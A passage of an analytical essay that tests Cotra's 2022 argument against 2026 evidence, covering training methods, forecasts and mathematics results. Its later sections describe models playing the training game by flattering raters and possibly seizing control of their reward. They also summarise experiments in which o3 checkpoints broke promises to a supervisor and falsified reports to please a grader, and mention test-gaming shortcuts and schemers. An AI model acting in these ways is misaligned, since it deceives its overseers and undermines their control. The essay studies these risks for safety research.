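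On-policy distillation takes its main idea from DAgger, a method from 2010, and its loss is an ordinary KL divergence. It now solves the problem of keeping ten or more sets of skills in one network, a problem absent from Cotra's plan for one giant training run. Lambert traces the version with many teachers to the model MiMo-V2-Flash and lists the latest GPT models among the later models trained with it.

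Mathematically, all three are variants of existing techniques, and a researcher from 2022 would have understood any of them within an hour. But that standard is so broad that almost anything trained by gradient descent would count as an "existing technique". Cotra's premise also allows the architecture to change, so very little could refute it.

It is fairer to ask whether a team from 2022 would have arrived at these methods simply by making the tasks harder and more varied. The team would probably have arrived at long reasoning, because R1-Zero's answers grew longer under a plain reward for correctness and format. Using AI judges is an obvious step once human labour runs short. Training specialist models separately and then distilling them is less obvious, and developers adopted it partly because they had had trouble with mixed training. Cotra was mostly right about the techniques, but left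 out a lot of engineering in saying that a team would only need to generate tasks and feed them in.

Feedback on internal computation is still mostly a research topic. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's activations, which is close to what Cotra excluded.

### What critics thought was missing

Many researchers in 2022 would have rejected the claim that existing techniques only needed scaling up. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey conducted that year by Julian Michael and colleagues, found that only 17% of the language-processing specialists surveyed agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. The respondents had guessed that 47% would agree. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine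 Intelligence* (2022) that neither scale nor reward would be enough. He wanted machines to learn a predictive model of the world, largely by observation, and to plan with it.

Language models have since become strong at programming and mathematics without LeCun's proposed architecture, so the objection has failed in those fields, though it is still somewhat persuasive for robots.

The doubts raised in 2026 are narrower. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked three researchers at smaller AI companies for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge answered that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, while a gap remained between those environments and the real world. He thought this unlikely, since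 RL already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT, said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user 100 times more productive, because the work slows down wherever the model's judgment is poor or it can't check itself. Charlie O'Neill wondered how far the transformer trained with RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

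One would expect poor judgment from models whose training works best when a program can check the answer. That weakness doesn't show whether they need more tasks or a new training method. Supporters of Cotra's view can argue that developers should build tasks that reward good judgment. Critics can respond that models won't learn research judgment from tasks that somebody already knows how to grade.

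In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems will speed up AI research so much over the next three years that a decade's progress takes about six months, with computing power and data roughly fixed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such a speed-up above 50% and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

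Erdil's forecast is compatible with Cotra's third premise, although it is often quoted as scepticism about current methods. One can believe that existing techniques will be enough once scaled up and still expect the necessary growth in computing and data to take many more years. Cotra's own essay gave a range of 15 to 30 years.

### Mathematics and Patel's change of mind

The strongest recent evidence for scaling comes from mathematics. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

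The speed of progress did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof, and sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees, but replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities and that AI research may need them even less. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. Current models are good at working through thousands of such changes.

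That point seems fair for small improvements, but it is weaker for experiments that take weeks on thousands of processors. A company can try only a few ideas at that scale, so the poor judgment that Schulman describes would do more harm. Patel also cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress was twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but this finding, too, covers only well-scoped tasks.

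The mathematical results support Cotra's argument by showing that training can enable a model to solve some problems that nobody had solved, so imitating people did not limit it to what people had already done. This support is limited because proofs are among the easiest kinds of research to check, and because the companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to rule out that a new technique produced the results.

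In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel repeats an older complaint that current models still lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at ordinary jobs. If models need to keep learning from experience as an employee does, and more RL doesn't teach them how, Cotra's third premise would be false for much of the economy even if it held for mathematics.

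### Why a model might learn to please its raters

Cotra's main conclusion was that if companies raced to scale up this kind of training with only basic safety measures, the most likely result would be a model that eventually took control from people.

Suppose human raters judge 1,000 answers and are wrong about 20. No strategy can exploit random errors, but if the errors are systematic, a model that understands the raters can predict them. It can then earn 1,000 points by saying what the raters believe, while an honest model earns 980. Cotra gives the example of a model that discovers that the Earth goes round the Sun while its raters work for the Catholic Church in the 1400s.

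A capable model would also know that it is in training and roughly how its rewards are determined. RL would therefore favour doing whatever raters score most highly, even when it conflicts with what they intend, which Cotra calls playing the training game. During training, this looks like good behaviour with some flattery. After release, when many copies act in the world faster than people can follow, the model might secure the most reward by taking over the process that assigns it. Cotra thought most other motives the model might have would also give it reason to take control.

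In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra responds to the obvious remedies. Better raters would help, but the model could behave as if the best available raters were always watching and exploit their mistakes. More varied raters might cancel out some biases, but flattery works on nearly everyone. Developers could set up tempting chances to cheat and punish the model for taking them. That would make it more cautious, partly because it would be less sure which chances were real.

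Cotra admitted that researchers could learn little about any of this from experiments in 2022, because models didn't yet understand their situation well enough to play the training game, though they now do.

### Testing o3 for reward-seeking

A model that serves its developers behaves the same as one that serves its grader (whatever scores its outputs) as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model thinks about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

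They could not just state the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test. They instead fine-tuned each model on invented memos, news articles and textbooks that presented the preference as fact, about 4,600 documents for each invented fact. Every experiment used two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader favours a certain coding style and the users favour its opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

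gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate when the users favour it

The conflict between grader and users is essential because, in early trials with only one authority, models assumed that other authorities would agree with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a run in which OpenAI trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They tested three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and four authorities, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions for each pair gave 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's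 favour grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little.

The researchers then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
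|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by 68. OpenAI's leadership always preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred, so the late checkpoint was following the grader's preference over its developers'. A second test, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

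The late checkpoint had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed its behavior little, while those describing a grader that rewards honesty changed it a great deal. The checkpoint seemed to have behaved from the start as if the grader rewarded finishing.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known authority. The measure identified the right authority in nearly every case, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They also examined models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat for reward. For one style choice, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

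This is good evidence that RL made one important model more attentive to its grader, but it is less clear how general the effect is. The increase was small and the evidence mixed on two of the four main coding tests. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after its RL, and did not find the effect. The difference could come from the amount or kind of RL, or from whether the models can reason about graders at all.

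### Why varied tasks may make it worse

Training on diverse tasks is central to Cotra's account of how a model becomes capable. Some researchers hoped it would also make models safer, by ruling out wrong lessons that happen to fit a narrow set of examples. Recent theory suggests that it instead makes models more likely to seek reward.

If 1,000 successful updates all come from a single environment, a trick that works only there could be reinforced by every one of them. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick is reinforced by ten, while reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, could be reinforced by all 1,000 because it works in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model, in which enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even when it starts out very rare.

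In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a more general framework, trait selection decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and the team checked it on several RL pipelines. They want to give researchers measurements for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The argument from diversity needs such tests because helping the user also works across environments when the rewards are good, so diversity alone doesn't determine which general strategy the model learns.

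Ordinary performance scores may not show whether existing techniques only need scaling up. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled a test. In some cases, performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common.

### The case for well-meaning models

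Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from July 2022, is a well-known reply to this way of thinking. In RL, the reward is a number that multiplies a gradient. It strengthens whatever computation led to a good action, which doesn't require the model to have reward as its goal. A model that earned its rewards by helping people may simply have become more inclined to help.

Others add that honesty or obedience may be an especially simple and natural strategy for training to find. Cotra was unconvinced, and thought it dangerous to bet that training would be powerful enough to produce a transformative model but still favour good behaviour when another strategy reliably scored higher. According to the appendices, it would be persuasive if researchers repeatedly predicted the particular way a model would fail to pursue what its training rewarded.

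That asks too much of the optimists, because the advantage of pleasing raters may be small. In the example with 1,000 answers, it is 0.02 points per answer. If we model the choice of strategy as a single choice under a KL penalty of strength β, training multiplies the odds of the pleasing strategy by e^(0.02/β). With β = 0.02, as in InstructGPT, odds of 1 to 1,000 become 2.7 to 1,000, so the model's starting dispositions determine the outcome. With β = 0.002, they become 22 to 1. Turner's picture fits light training of a model that starts out well-meaning, while Cotra's fits heavy optimisation, and developers have been moving towards heavier RL.

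Researchers have also been working on pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data can make misaligned behaviour rarer. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they are a poor guide to how the finished product behaves. Patel notes that today's models mostly seem pretty nice, though Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how far that applies to more powerful ones. Niceness is weak evidence that existing techniques only need scaling up, since a model optimizing for its graders' approval would usually be nice too.

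Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that seeks reward from a schemer, which behaves well in training only to serve a long-term goal of its own. A schemer needs extra reasoning to connect that goal to good behavior in training, and that reasoning might weaken during training if it never affects the score. A model that seeks only its next score could still do serious harm, but people would have some influence over it as long as they controlled the scoring.

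### How soon the danger might come

If both halves of Cotra's argument are right, the danger grows as companies succeed in scaling these techniques, so it matters how quickly they do. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, thinks there is little time left. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers proceed as fast as they can, and wants them to pause work on better frontier algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.
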